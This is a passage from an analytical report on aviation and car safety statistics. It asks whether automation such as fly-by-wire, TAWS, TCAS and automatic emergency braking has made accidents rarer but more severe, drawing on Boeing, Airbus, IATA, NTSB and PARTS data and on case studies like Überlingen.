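Unlike experiments, airline accident records count real accidents and flights, going back to the first jet airliners. But many things besides automation changed over those decades, so the records are much better evidence on whether accidents have become worse than on whether automation is the reason.

### The long decline

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers jets heavier than about 27 tonnes, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union. From 1959 to 2025 these aircraft made 998 million departures and had 2,219 accidents, 645 of them fatal. Boeing counts an event as an accident if someone suffers a serious or fatal injury or the aircraft suffers substantial damage. From 2006–2015 to 2016–2025 the accident rate fell by 35 per cent and the fatal accident rate by 60 per cent, while departures rose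 by 22 per cent. A smaller share of accidents was therefore fatal in the second decade.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by cockpit technology and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each.

| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
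| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early automatic flight systems | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic thrust | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computer | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers move the wing and tail surfaces in response to the pilot's controls. Flight envelope protection is software that keeps such an aircraft within safe limits, for example by preventing a stall.

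Each generation has a lower rate than the one before, and the last rate is about a sixtieth of the first. But Airbus plots a generation only while it makes more than a million flights a year, so the four rates come from different periods. A first-generation jet flying in 1975 also relied on the airports, air traffic control and pilot training of 1975. Only the rates of 0.14 and 0.04 cover the same years, and the lower one rests on fewer than ten fatal accidents in the whole decade, since Generation 4 made about 21 million flights in 2025 and fewer in earlier years.

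### Have the remaining accidents become deadlier?

The number of deaths per flight is the product of the accident rate, the share of accidents that are fatal, and the average number of deaths in a fatal accident. If automation made accidents rarer but worse, the accident rate would fall while at least one of the other two factors rose.

The figures for 1959–2015 are Boeing's totals minus those for the last decade. The departures and the separate 2006–2015 column come from the 2016 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary*. The rates are approximate because Boeing revises its counts between editions.

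| | 1959–2015 | 2006–2015 only | 2016–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1,913 | 386 | 306 |
| Fatal accidents | 614 | 65 | 31 |
| Deaths on board | 29,319 | 3,191 | 1,115 |
| Departures (millions) | 713 | 227 | 285 |
| Accidents per million departures | 2.68 | 1.70 | 1.07 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 32% | 17% | 10% |
| Deaths on board per fatal accident | 48 | 49 | 36 |
| Deaths on board per million departures | 41 | 14 | 3.9 |

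Deaths per departure in the last decade were less than a tenth of the 1959–2015 average. The accident rate fell by a factor of 2.5, the share of accidents that were fatal by a factor of 3.2, and deaths per fatal accident by a factor of 1.3. The average number of deaths on board per accident, fatal or not, fell from about 15 to fewer than four.

The share of accidents that are fatal depends on how thoroughly minor accidents are recorded. If record-keepers in the 1960s missed some tail strikes and collapsed landing gear, the early share is too high and the improvement looks larger than it was. Destroyed aircraft are harder to miss, and Boeing counts an accident as a hull loss if the aircraft is destroyed, or damaged and not repaired. About 51 per cent of hull losses killed someone in 1959–2015, against 30 per cent in 2016–2025. This measure is also imperfect, because owners write off old aircraft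 after damage that they would repair on a new one. IATA stopped publishing hull-loss rates in 2025 for that reason.

The rate of accidents that both destroyed an aircraft and killed someone fell from 0.70 per million departures in 1959–2015 to 0.08 in 2016–2025. This rate matters because average severity can fall even when grave accidents become more common.

The average of 36 deaths also includes fatal accidents in which nobody on board died. Boeing's 2023 edition lists three in 2022. An airliner landing in Guinea hit a motorcycle carrying two security officers, another hit a fire engine during take-off in Peru, and an engine killed a ramp worker at a gate in the United States. Such accidents lower the average because they count as fatal accidents but add no deaths on board.

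### The crashes that the counts leave out

Boeing's figures leave out the worst airline disaster of 2025, the crash of Air India flight 171. The Boeing 787 crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing and Airbus both exclude any crash whose type the official investigation has not determined. Including this one would raise Boeing's average for the last decade from 36 deaths per fatal accident to about 42, with 1,356 deaths in 32 accidents.

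Airbus attributes the crash to a loss of engine thrust, but investigators had not explained the loss by the summer of 2026. *Air India Crash* (IANS, 2026) reports that in late July the Indian government told Parliament that tests had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel control switches, and that the whole thrust control module was being inspected in Seattle. The minister said the final report was in its final stages. India had still not published a full report by 3 August, according to *Indien* (aero.de, 2026), so it was not yet known whether automation played any part in the crash.

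China Eastern flight 5735 is missing too. *Flightradar24 provides detailed flight data for China Eastern crash* (Thomas, 2022) reports that the Boeing 737 dived from cruising height in March 2022, killing 132 people. Boeing's list of accidents for 2022 omits the crash, and the 2026 edition appears to as well, since it records only 68 deaths on board during cruise and 71 during descent for the whole decade. Flightradar24's *China Eastern Airlines flight 5735 crashes en route to Guangzhou* reproduces a letter in which the Chinese regulator refused to release its progress report on the grounds that doing so could endanger national security and social stability. With both crashes included, the last decade has 1,488 deaths in 33 fatal accidents, an average of 45 each.

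The same rule used to exclude EgyptAir flight 804, which crashed in 2016 with 66 people on board. An international classification group has since moved it from "unknown" to "fire", and Boeing's 2026 edition counts it. A tail strike is easy to classify, but a crash that leaves no survivors and little wreckage may take investigators years to explain. Leaving out unexplained crashes tends to remove some of the deadliest accidents and makes the most recent decade look milder than it will once the investigations end.

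The data for the earlier period also have gaps. Boeing's 2016 edition omitted Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board. Its totals for 1959–2015 also had five more fatal accidents and 327 more deaths than the 2026 edition implies for the same years. Adding flight 370 and these other accidents and deaths barely changes the earlier average, which remains at about 48 deaths per fatal accident, because the period includes more than 600 fatal accidents.

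Boeing also excludes deliberate acts, so its list for 2015 has no deaths on board, although a co-pilot flew a Germanwings airliner into the French Alps that March and killed everyone on the plane. This is reasonable for a study of accidents, but a full account of automation would have to include such crashes if their prevention were counted as a benefit of a future system.

With the omitted crashes restored, fatal accidents killed an average of 45 people in the last decade, compared with 48 before that. These averages do not support the claim that the remaining accidents are worse. They also do not show that the accidents are milder, since one more crash that killed 300 people would have raised the recent average to about 53.

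### IATA's record since 2016

IATA's figures also include smaller aircraft, such as turboprops, and the crash of Air India 171. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives an accident rate of 1.61 per million flights in 2016 and 1.32 in 2025. The five-year average of its fatality risk, which does not account for aircraft size, has stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 per million flights since 2019. If the accident rate were falling while the risk of death stayed constant, accidents would be getting worse.

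However, the size of the fall in accidents depends heavily on the starting year. The rate was the highest of the decade in 2016 and the lowest, 1.06, in 2017. The five-year average fell from 1.97 in 2016 to 1.26 in 2021 and has stayed between 1.25 and 1.31 since, so both the accident rate and the fatality risk have levelled off.

Dividing the five-year fatality risk by the five-year accident rate gives the average share of occupants killed in an accident. This share was about 11 per cent in 2012–2016, just under 9 per cent in 2015–2019 and just over 9 per cent in 2021–2025. Inflation has lowered the later figures somewhat, because IATA's damage threshold is fixed and less severe accidents now meet it.

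Counting only fatal accidents avoids the inflation problem. IATA recorded one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Together with the fatality risk, these rates imply that an average fatal accident killed about 73 per cent of the people on board in the earlier period and about 67 per cent in the later one. If the severity claim were correct, this share should have risen. The fall is only weak evidence of improvement, because it is small and the later period had only about six fatal accidents a year.

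### Why a few crashes dominate a year

Air India 171 and PSA Airlines flight 5342, which collided with an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 with 64 people on board, accounted for over 77 per cent of the 394 deaths on board that IATA counted in 2025. They made up a much smaller share of IATA's fatality risk. A risk of 0.17 per million over 38.7 million flights is equivalent to losing about 6.6 aircraft with everyone on board, and these two crashes account for about two of those. The rest came from accidents such as the Russian turboprop that flew into the ground in July and killed 48 people. Most of the rise in fatality risk, from 0.06 in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, therefore came from accidents to smaller aircraft that got much less attention.

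Deaths can jump from one year to the next without a change in the underlying danger. Suppose jets have three fatal accidents in an average year, about the rate Boeing counted over the last decade, and that nine in ten kill 20 people and one in ten kills 200. The average is then 38 deaths per fatal accident, close to the 36 in Boeing's data, and the large crashes cause just over half of all deaths.

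If the accidents happen independently, about 74 per cent of years will have no large crash, 22 per cent will have one and 4 per cent will have more. A year without a large crash would have about 54 deaths on average, and a year with one would have about 254. Deaths could therefore rise almost fivefold from one year to the next even if the chance of each kind of crash stayed the same.

Much of this noise remains even in ten years of data. Under the same assumptions, a decade with 31 fatal accidents would usually average between about 20 and 57 deaths per fatal accident. Boeing's figures of 36 and 48 are both well inside that range, as are the corrected figures of 42 and 45. Airbus uses ten-year averages because a single year is a poor guide to the trend. Averaging over ten years works better for accident rates than for deaths per accident, because the number of deaths varies so much from crash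 to crash.

The choice of which flights to count adds another source of variation. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) includes any aircraft model certified to carry more than 14 passengers, down to old piston-engined ones, while ICAO counts only scheduled flights by aircraft over 5.7 tonnes. For 2025, the four organisations give these totals:

| | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths | Deaths per fatal accident |
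|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 36 | 3 | 67 | 22 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 101 | 12 | 420 | 35 |
| IATA | 51 | 8 | 394 | 49 |
| ICAO | 85 | 4 | 387 | 97 |

Deaths per fatal accident for the same year vary more than fourfold depending on the counting rules. Boeing's figure is lowest because it omits Air India 171. ICAO's is highest because it includes that crash but leaves out small fatal accidents on cargo and charter flights, which would have lowered the average. ICAO's deaths include people outside the aircraft, while the other three columns cover only people on board.

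Deaths per fatal accident rose from 2024 to 2025 in all three counts that give both years: from 30 to 97 for ICAO, 35 to 49 for IATA and 18 to 35 for the Flight Safety Foundation. All three include Air India 171, so their agreement is not independent confirmation that accidents are getting worse.

### How much of the decline is due to automation?

Airbus makes a strong case for its technology. It reports that the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91 per cent lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3, and the rate from running off the runway is 60 per cent lower. Flight envelope protection is meant to prevent loss of control, so a large fall in that kind of accident is better evidence that it works than a fall in accidents overall. Accidents in which crews fly a working aircraft into the ground also fell sharply between generations 2 and 3.

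Comparing whole generations still exaggerates the effect of the cockpit. Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 2025, all involving generation 3 aircraft. A helicopter hit the PSA jet. A Boeing 747 freighter veered off a runway in Hong Kong and struck a ground vehicle, killing two people in it. An engine came off the wing of a 34-year-old MD-11 freighter as it took off from Louisville. Flight envelope protection would not have stopped the engine from coming off or the helicopter from crossing the approach path. Generation 3 includes many old aircraft and freighters, so its higher accident rate reflects age and type of work as well as cockpit design.

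The two most common short-haul families allow a closer comparison, since Airbus puts the A320 family in generation 4 and the Boeing 737-600 to -900 series in generation 3. Boeing's lifetime rates for accidents that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone are almost the same, at 0.07 per million departures for the older A320 models and 0.08 for the 737s. The hull-loss rates are 0.17 for the A320s and 0.16 for the 737s. The A320 entered service about a decade before these 737s, when flying was more dangerous, so the figures probably understate the advantage of its design. But if fly-by-wire alone made fatal accidents three times rarer, we would expect a larger difference.

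Accidents caused by automation can also raise the accident rate of a supposedly less automated generation. Airbus places the Boeing 737 MAX in generation 3, so that generation's record includes the aircraft's two crashes in which an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down. Those crashes killed 346 people, or 31 per cent of the deaths on board that Boeing counts for 2016–2025.

Factors other than the aircraft have very large effects on accident rates. By Boeing's count, airlines based in Western and Central Africa had 23.3 jet accidents per million departures in 2016–2025, against 0.65 for airlines in Asia and the Pacific. The African rate is based on only 12 accidents, but the 36-fold difference is much larger than the threefold difference between generations 3 and 4. Airlines in the two regions differ in fleet age, maintenance, airports and regulators, and the accident rates do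 not show how much each of these contributes.

In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's operational safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 2.55. The audit may explain some of the difference, but so may aircraft type, because the other airlines fly mostly turboprops, which have more accidents per flight than jets.

Airports affect how severe accidents are. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones. If airports removed such obstacles, deaths per accident would fall without any change to the aircraft. If airlines flew larger or fuller aircraft, deaths per fatal accident on Boeing's measure would rise even if failures were no worse. ICAO's totals for 2025 come to about 130 passengers per flight, and if airlines carried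 twice as many per flight, the same crash would kill about twice as many people.

The improvement began before computers, when crews flew with dials and gauges. Boeing says the fatal accident rate improved dramatically in the first decade of the jet age. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Airlines made teamwork training standard for crews in the 1980s, just as the third and fourth generations of jets entered service, so a graph of accident rates cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the new aircraft.

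Expected loss fell while automation spread. Deaths on board per million departures dropped from about 14 in 2006–2015 to about 5 in 2016–2025, even with the 737 MAX crashes, China Eastern 5735 and Air India 171 included. New failures from automation therefore did not outweigh the overall improvement in safety. They could still have outweighed automation's own safety benefits, if better training and airports alone produced a large enough gain. Testing that requires comparing aircraft that have a particular device with similar aircraft that lack it, on similar flights in the same years.

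## Terrain warning and collision avoidance in airliners

Two cockpit devices, the terrain warning system (TAWS) and the collision avoidance system (TCAS), allow a better test than comparing whole generations of aircraft, because each is designed to prevent one kind of accident. TCAS detects other aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. Both devices have a low degree of automation, because the pilots normally still do the flying. If they work, the accidents they target should have declined faster than other accidents. Investigations should reveal any accident the devices helped to cause.

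### How terrain warning works

TAWS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, often in darkness or cloud. In the 1960s the engineer Don Bateman worked on a warning device with Scandinavian Airlines, which had lost an aircraft this way in Turkey in 1960. NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, from the US business aviation association, credits him with the first working ground proximity warning system (GPWS). It worked in four steps:

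1. A radio altimeter sent radio waves straight down and timed the echo, which gave the height above the ground directly below.
2. A computer worked out how quickly that height was shrinking. This closure rate rises when the aircraft descends, and also when it flies level over rising ground.
3. If the aircraft was descending or closing on the ground too fast for its height, the crew heard a call such as "SINK RATE" or "PULL UP".
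4. Every normal landing also brings an aircraft close to the ground. To avoid an alarm each time, the system relaxed or dropped most of its warnings once the crew had lowered the wheels and set the flaps for landing.

Because the altimeter pointed straight down, GPWS gave little warning of steep ground ahead. An aircraft flying level at 250 knots, about 130 metres per second, and 600 metres above a valley floor has about 46 seconds before it hits ground that starts to rise by one metre in ten. If the mountainside rises at 45 degrees, it has less than five. The crew might also get no warning if an aircraft set up to land descended gently towards a field several kilometres short of the runway, because its readings looked like those of a normal landing.

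Some airlines installed GPWS voluntarily. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain west of Washington, killing all 92 people on board. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a horn on the radio altimeter first sounded about six seconds before impact. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made GPWS compulsory for US airlines that year.

Steep ground remained a problem. In December 1995 American Airlines flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali in Colombia, although it had GPWS. A writer in the pilots' forum thread *Don Bateman* recalls that Bateman already had a working model of a better system by then. The writer adds that some people thought the aircraft would have cleared the ridge if the crew had retracted the speed brakes, panels that increase drag.

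That better system, now known as TAWS, came into use in the 1990s. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, TAWS compares the aircraft's position with a nearly worldwide database of terrain and obstacles, so it can warn of a mountain before the ground below begins to rise. At 250 knots, a warning one minute ahead comes almost eight kilometres before the terrain. The database also includes runways, so the system can warn a crew about to land where there isn't one. US rules required TAWS on existing airliners by 2005. The system now depends on accurate position and map data, and an error in either can produce a false warning or prevent a real one.

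### The fall in CFIT accidents

All the before-and-after figures show a steep fall in the rate of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). Flight Safety Australia's obituary *Don Bateman* puts the rate for scheduled airlines at 1.5 accidents per million departures when Bateman started and 0.15 by 2015. Honeywell (2014), which makes the warning system, says CFIT accidents fell from about one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million (from about 0.33 to less than 0.05 per million). The starting rates differ more than fourfold, perhaps because they cover different airlines or years, but both sources imply a fall of at least 85 per cent.

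Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents involving controlled flight into terrain is 87 per cent lower for third-generation jets than for the second generation. The overall rate fell by 94 per cent over the last 20 years, while the share of flights with both a flight management computer and a terrain warning system rose from 68 to 99 per cent. If only flights without this equipment had such accidents, and their risk stayed the same, the fall in their share from 32 to 1 per cent would cut the overall rate by about 97 per cent. The actual fall is close to that, which is consistent with the equipment preventing nearly all such accidents.

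But like other comparisons between generations, this one does not isolate the effect of a single device. The third generation also brought electronic maps, which made crews less likely to get lost, and Airbus credits the combination.

Airbus counts no controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents for fourth-generation jets in the last decade. That could easily be luck, because the third generation's rate is only about 0.01 per million flights. Fourth-generation jets made fewer than 210 million flights in that time, so they would have had about two such accidents at most at the third generation's rate.

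Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025, one of them CFIT. By Airbus's count, CFIT caused 18 per cent of fatal accidents in 2005–2025, so most of the CFIT accidents probably happened in the first half of that period. The one in Boeing's count involved a 747 freighter that flew past the runway at Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, in fog in January 2017 and crashed into houses, killing the four crew and 35 people on the ground. Its autopilot had followed a false guidance signal.

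Aircraft with and without TAWS are hard to compare cleanly because the mandates equipped most of the fleet within a few years, and the aircraft left out differ in age, airline and route. The closest evidence is geographical. Flight Safety Australia notes that many of the CFIT accidents behind the 2015 rate happened in regions where regulators did not require a terrain warning system. We would expect this if the device works, but such regions may also have poorer airports and weaker oversight.

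CFIT accidents still happen among aircraft that Boeing and Airbus leave out of their statistics, such as the Russian turboprop that crashed in July 2025. Others happen after the crew dismisses a warning. In May 2012, a new Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia hit Mount Salak, killing 45 people. TAWS had sounded more than 30 seconds before the impact, but the captain took the warnings for a database error and switched the system off. The crew lost the benefit of TAWS but would have been no safer without it. The accident also shows why false alarms matter, since pilots who don't believe a warning won't act on it.

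Since a CFIT accident often kills everyone on board, preventing such accidents lowers average severity as well as frequency.

### How TCAS separates two aircraft

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, first asked for a collision avoidance system in 1969. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the Washington collision of January 2025, traces how long the change took. The FAA issued its rule in 1989, three years after an airliner and a small private aircraft collided near Cerritos, California, and 82 people died. Certain commercial aircraft have had to carry the current type, TCAS II, since 1993, according to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board. The system works like this:

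1. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio units that reply with data such as altitude. From the replies it calculates the distance, direction and height of each aircraft.
2. If another aircraft may come too close, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic" and its symbol changes on their display. This traffic advisory tells them to look for the other aircraft. They must not manoeuvre on the advisory alone.
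3. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb, descend or adjust the vertical speed. It never commands a turn.
4. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio, so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other a command to descend.
5. If the first command is not enough, TCAS strengthens or reverses it. FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) says that the system expects pilots to respond to such a change within two and a half seconds.

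TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is missing or switched off. If the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS, only the crew with TCAS gets a command.

Researchers estimate the benefit of TCAS II by simulating large numbers of encounters between aircraft with and without it. They have generally found that it cuts the risk of a midair collision by a factor of three to five. This estimate includes the collisions that TCAS causes as well as those it prevents, and it depends heavily on how reliably the simulated pilots obey the system. The NTSB cites simulations in which the successor system, ACAS Xa, was 20 per cent safer than TCAS II and issued 65 per cent fewer alerts.

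Real collisions are too rare to check these estimates. Boeing counts one midair collision among the 31 fatal accidents of the last decade, which is low given how busy the airspace has become. If the number of aircraft in the same airspace doubles, the number of pairs that could collide roughly quadruples, so each flight's risk would double without better safeguards.

EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes a case in which TCAS worked as intended. A controller told a Boeing 737 to climb immediately to avoid an Airbus A320, while TCAS commanded the 737 to descend and the A320 to climb. Both crews followed TCAS, which meant the 737's crew went against the controller's instruction. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally.

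### Überlingen: one crew obeyed the controller, the other the device

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a Boeing 757 freighter collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, and both had working TCAS II.

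| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. TCAS commands it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot begins to obey TCAS |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
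| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official duties on this flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The controller then told them the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left.

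The collision could not have happened in this way without TCAS. If neither aircraft had carried it, the Boeing would probably have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended as instructed. The Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when their paths crossed, so they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart, slightly more than the normal 1,000 feet. They would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The collision required one crew to follow the controller while the other followed TCAS. This confirms the claim that automation can create new kinds of failure, even though TCAS worked as its designers intended.

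TCAS was one of several causes. The controller was handling three aircraft alone at two workstations because his colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and the direct telephone lines to other control centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. BFU also blamed the international rules on TCAS, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory.

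The correct advice already existed. According to a letter from ICAO (2002), its 1997 training guidance told pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with the controller. Two jets had also nearly collided over Japan in 2001, when the crew of a Boeing 747 ignored a TCAS command to climb and kept descending, while the crew of a DC-10 obeyed a command to descend. The aviation magazine FlightGlobal reports that the jets came within ten metres of each other and avoided a collision only because the pilots could see each other's aircraft and manoeuvred violently. Japan then reversed its national advice and recommended that pilots follow TCAS.

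Three months after the collision, BFU asked ICAO to make it compulsory for pilots to obey TCAS commands. ICAO (2003) adopted new requirements for airline procedures and training in March 2003, which took effect that November. Under the amended rules, pilots must follow a TCAS command even if the controller says otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Ground proximity and stall warnings still take precedence over TCAS. According to FlightGlobal, TCAS takes priority over the controller because its data are faster and more accurate than the controller's radar, especially when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly.

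Under the new rule, pilots no longer decided whether to obey a TCAS command. Coordinated commands work only if both crews obey, so a crew that stops to judge whether its command is right makes the system less safe. BFU accepted this and called for clear, uniform rules and better training. The controller at Überlingen never knew that the Boeing was descending too, and BFU also called for a link to send TCAS commands to controllers automatically.

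### False alarms and the injuries of 2025

TCAS often commands a manoeuvre when there is no real danger. The NTSB explains that an aircraft climbing quickly towards its assigned level can trigger a command in another aircraft flying 1,000 feet above that level, even though the climbing aircraft is about to level off. Commands are also common when pilots are keeping a safe distance by eye, because the TCAS calculation doesn't allow for the smaller gaps that are normal then.

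Sudden manoeuvres can hurt people who are not wearing seat belts. Boeing's list of 36 accidents in 2025 includes two in which a cruising jet responded to a TCAS command and one person was seriously injured: a Norwegian Boeing 737 over Sweden on 18 June and a Delta Airbus A320 over Virginia on 28 August. Neither aircraft was damaged. Boeing's list does not show whether either jet was in real danger of a collision. If neither was, the automation led to injuries without preventing a collision.

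Pilots' responses can add to the danger. The FAA warns that excessive responses may interfere with other traffic and trigger further commands. EUROCONTROL (2003) published a bulletin on the most common command, "Adjust Vertical Speed", because inaccurate responses to it were a risk. A later software version, 7.1, refined the logic and the wording.

These accidents are the opposite of what critics of automation expect. TCAS prevents collisions that would kill nearly everyone on both aircraft, but causes some accidents that injure one person. It therefore makes the average accident less severe, and could even increase the number of accidents while reducing deaths.

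### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342 collided with an army helicopter as it came in to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner had TCAS II, and the NTSB found that it operated as designed. About 20 seconds before the collision, the crew heard the traffic advisory "Traffic, traffic", which didn't include the helicopter's direction. They were busy with the landing and had trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. They saw the helicopter about one second before impact.

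They never received a command because TCAS blocks all commands below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. The designers chose this limit because aircraft waiting to take off used to trigger commands in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which weakens this reason, but the limit has stayed the same.

The helicopter had no TCAS and was not required to have one. Its crew missed most of the controller's instruction to pass behind the airliner because one of them was pressing the transmit button. The controller's conflict alert went off so often that it could be heard during 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident. The NTSB estimates that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are nuisance alerts. The controller responded about six seconds after the final alert.

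In simulations of the accident, the newer ACAS Xa cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent when it was allowed to issue commands down to 300 feet. With its existing limits, it would have given a traffic advisory eight seconds earlier but still no command. The 90 per cent figure applies only to this encounter and assumes that the crew would have obeyed. It does not measure how many needless commands a lower limit would cause elsewhere, and a sudden manoeuvre is more dangerous near the ground than at cruising height. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate a lower limit before requiring it.

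The NTSB mainly blamed the collision on the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. It listed the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor. The crew would have had even less warning without TCAS, so the accident shows a gap in the device's protection rather than harm caused by it. Relying on TCAS could still have made people less careful, but the NTSB's findings point instead to years of reliance on pilots' eyesight.

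The collision also fits badly with Amalberti's argument that the remaining disasters in very safe systems come without warning. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. TCAS issued about 15 commands a month within ten nautical miles of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, so although it generates false alarms, it was also recording where aircraft came too close. The data were available to a safety programme that the FAA and airlines used, but nobody was actively monitoring them.

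### Harm removed and harm added

Terrain warning clearly does more good than harm, even if the device deserves only a small part of the credit for the fall in CFIT crashes. According to Honeywell's figures, the CFIT rate fell by at least 0.28 per million flights. At the 38.7 million flights that IATA counted in 2025, that is about 11 fewer crashes a year. If the device accounted for only a tenth of that drop, it would still prevent about one crash a year, typically with many deaths. The known harms are needless climbs and distraction, and none of the accidents described here began with a false terrain warning. For CFIT, neither the severity claim nor the net-harm claim holds up.

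TCAS has done more serious harm. The Überlingen collision, which killed 71 people, would almost certainly not have happened without it, and TCAS also causes occasional injuries. But in November 1996 a Saudi Boeing 747 and a Kazakh airliner, neither equipped with TCAS, collided near Delhi, killing 349 people. Preventing one collision of that size would save almost five times as many lives as were lost at Überlingen. The simulations suggest that TCAS prevents far more collisions than it causes, and the 2003 rule change was aimed at the conflict between controller and TCAS instructions that led to Überlingen.

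It is clearer that TCAS improved safety than by how much. Nobody can count the collisions it prevented, because two aircraft that followed its commands might have missed each other anyway. The mandate also left few comparable aircraft without the device, as happened with TAWS. Cars allow a better comparison because millions of otherwise similar ones, with and without a given safety feature, share the same roads.

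## Cars with and without driver assistance compared

For most of the past decade, buyers could often get the same model of car with or without automatic emergency braking. Manufacturers know which cars left the factory with it, and police reports or insurance claims show which of them crashed. Exposure is harder to measure. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, counts the years each car was insured. Its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has used miles estimated from odometer readings.

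The largest study needs no mileage at all. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a joint project of car makers and the regulator NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million cars from nine manufacturers and police reports from 16 US states. Its analysts took crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a measure of how much people drove it. If S is the number of crashes a feature should prevent and C the number of these control crashes, then

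effectiveness = 1 − (S ÷ C for cars with the feature) ÷ (S ÷ C for cars without it).

If cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times another vehicle hits them, and cars with it do so 50 times for every 100, emergency braking is 50 per cent effective.

The method assumes that the feature doesn't affect how often a car gets hit. But a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may get hit from behind, and the formula would treat that crash as evidence of more driving, which would make the feature look better. If false braking raised rear impacts by 10 per cent, for example, a true effectiveness of 50 per cent would appear as about 55. NHTSA's *PARTS* checked its crash-only method against one using actual mileage, and the two gave reductions of 48 and 50 per cent. A large hidden harm of this kind is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

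Differences between the cars and their owners can also bias the comparison. People who pay extra for a safety package may drive more carefully, and researchers can adjust for a driver's age and sex but not for temperament. Newer cars crash less for many reasons and are also more likely to have the feature. By model year 2020 so few cars lacked emergency braking that PARTS had no adequate comparison group. It measured how crash risk had fallen from one model year to the next among unequipped cars and assumed that the trend had continued. Manufacturers also sell features in packages, so a benefit attributed to a steering aid may come from better headlights. The data record what the factory installed, not whether the driver had it switched on.

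These comparisons will get harder as new cars without emergency braking become rare. In December 2026, IIHS announced that car makers had met the last milestone of a voluntary commitment to install it.

### What emergency braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, a camera or both to detect that a car is about to hit something ahead. It warns the driver and then brakes if a collision is imminent. In the PARTS data it roughly halved the number of crashes in which a car ran into the one in front. Features aimed at other crashes did much less:

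| Feature and the crashes it targets | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking: rear-end crashes | −49% | −55% | −42% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking: frontal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists | −8.5% (injury crashes only) | −8% | −10% |
| Lane keeping: one car leaving the road | −5% | −9% | not significant |
| Lane keeping and lane centring: one car leaving the road | −4% | −11% | −12% |

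Lane keeping steers briefly when the car drifts out of its lane, while lane centring steers continuously. A lane warning without steering had no significant effect.

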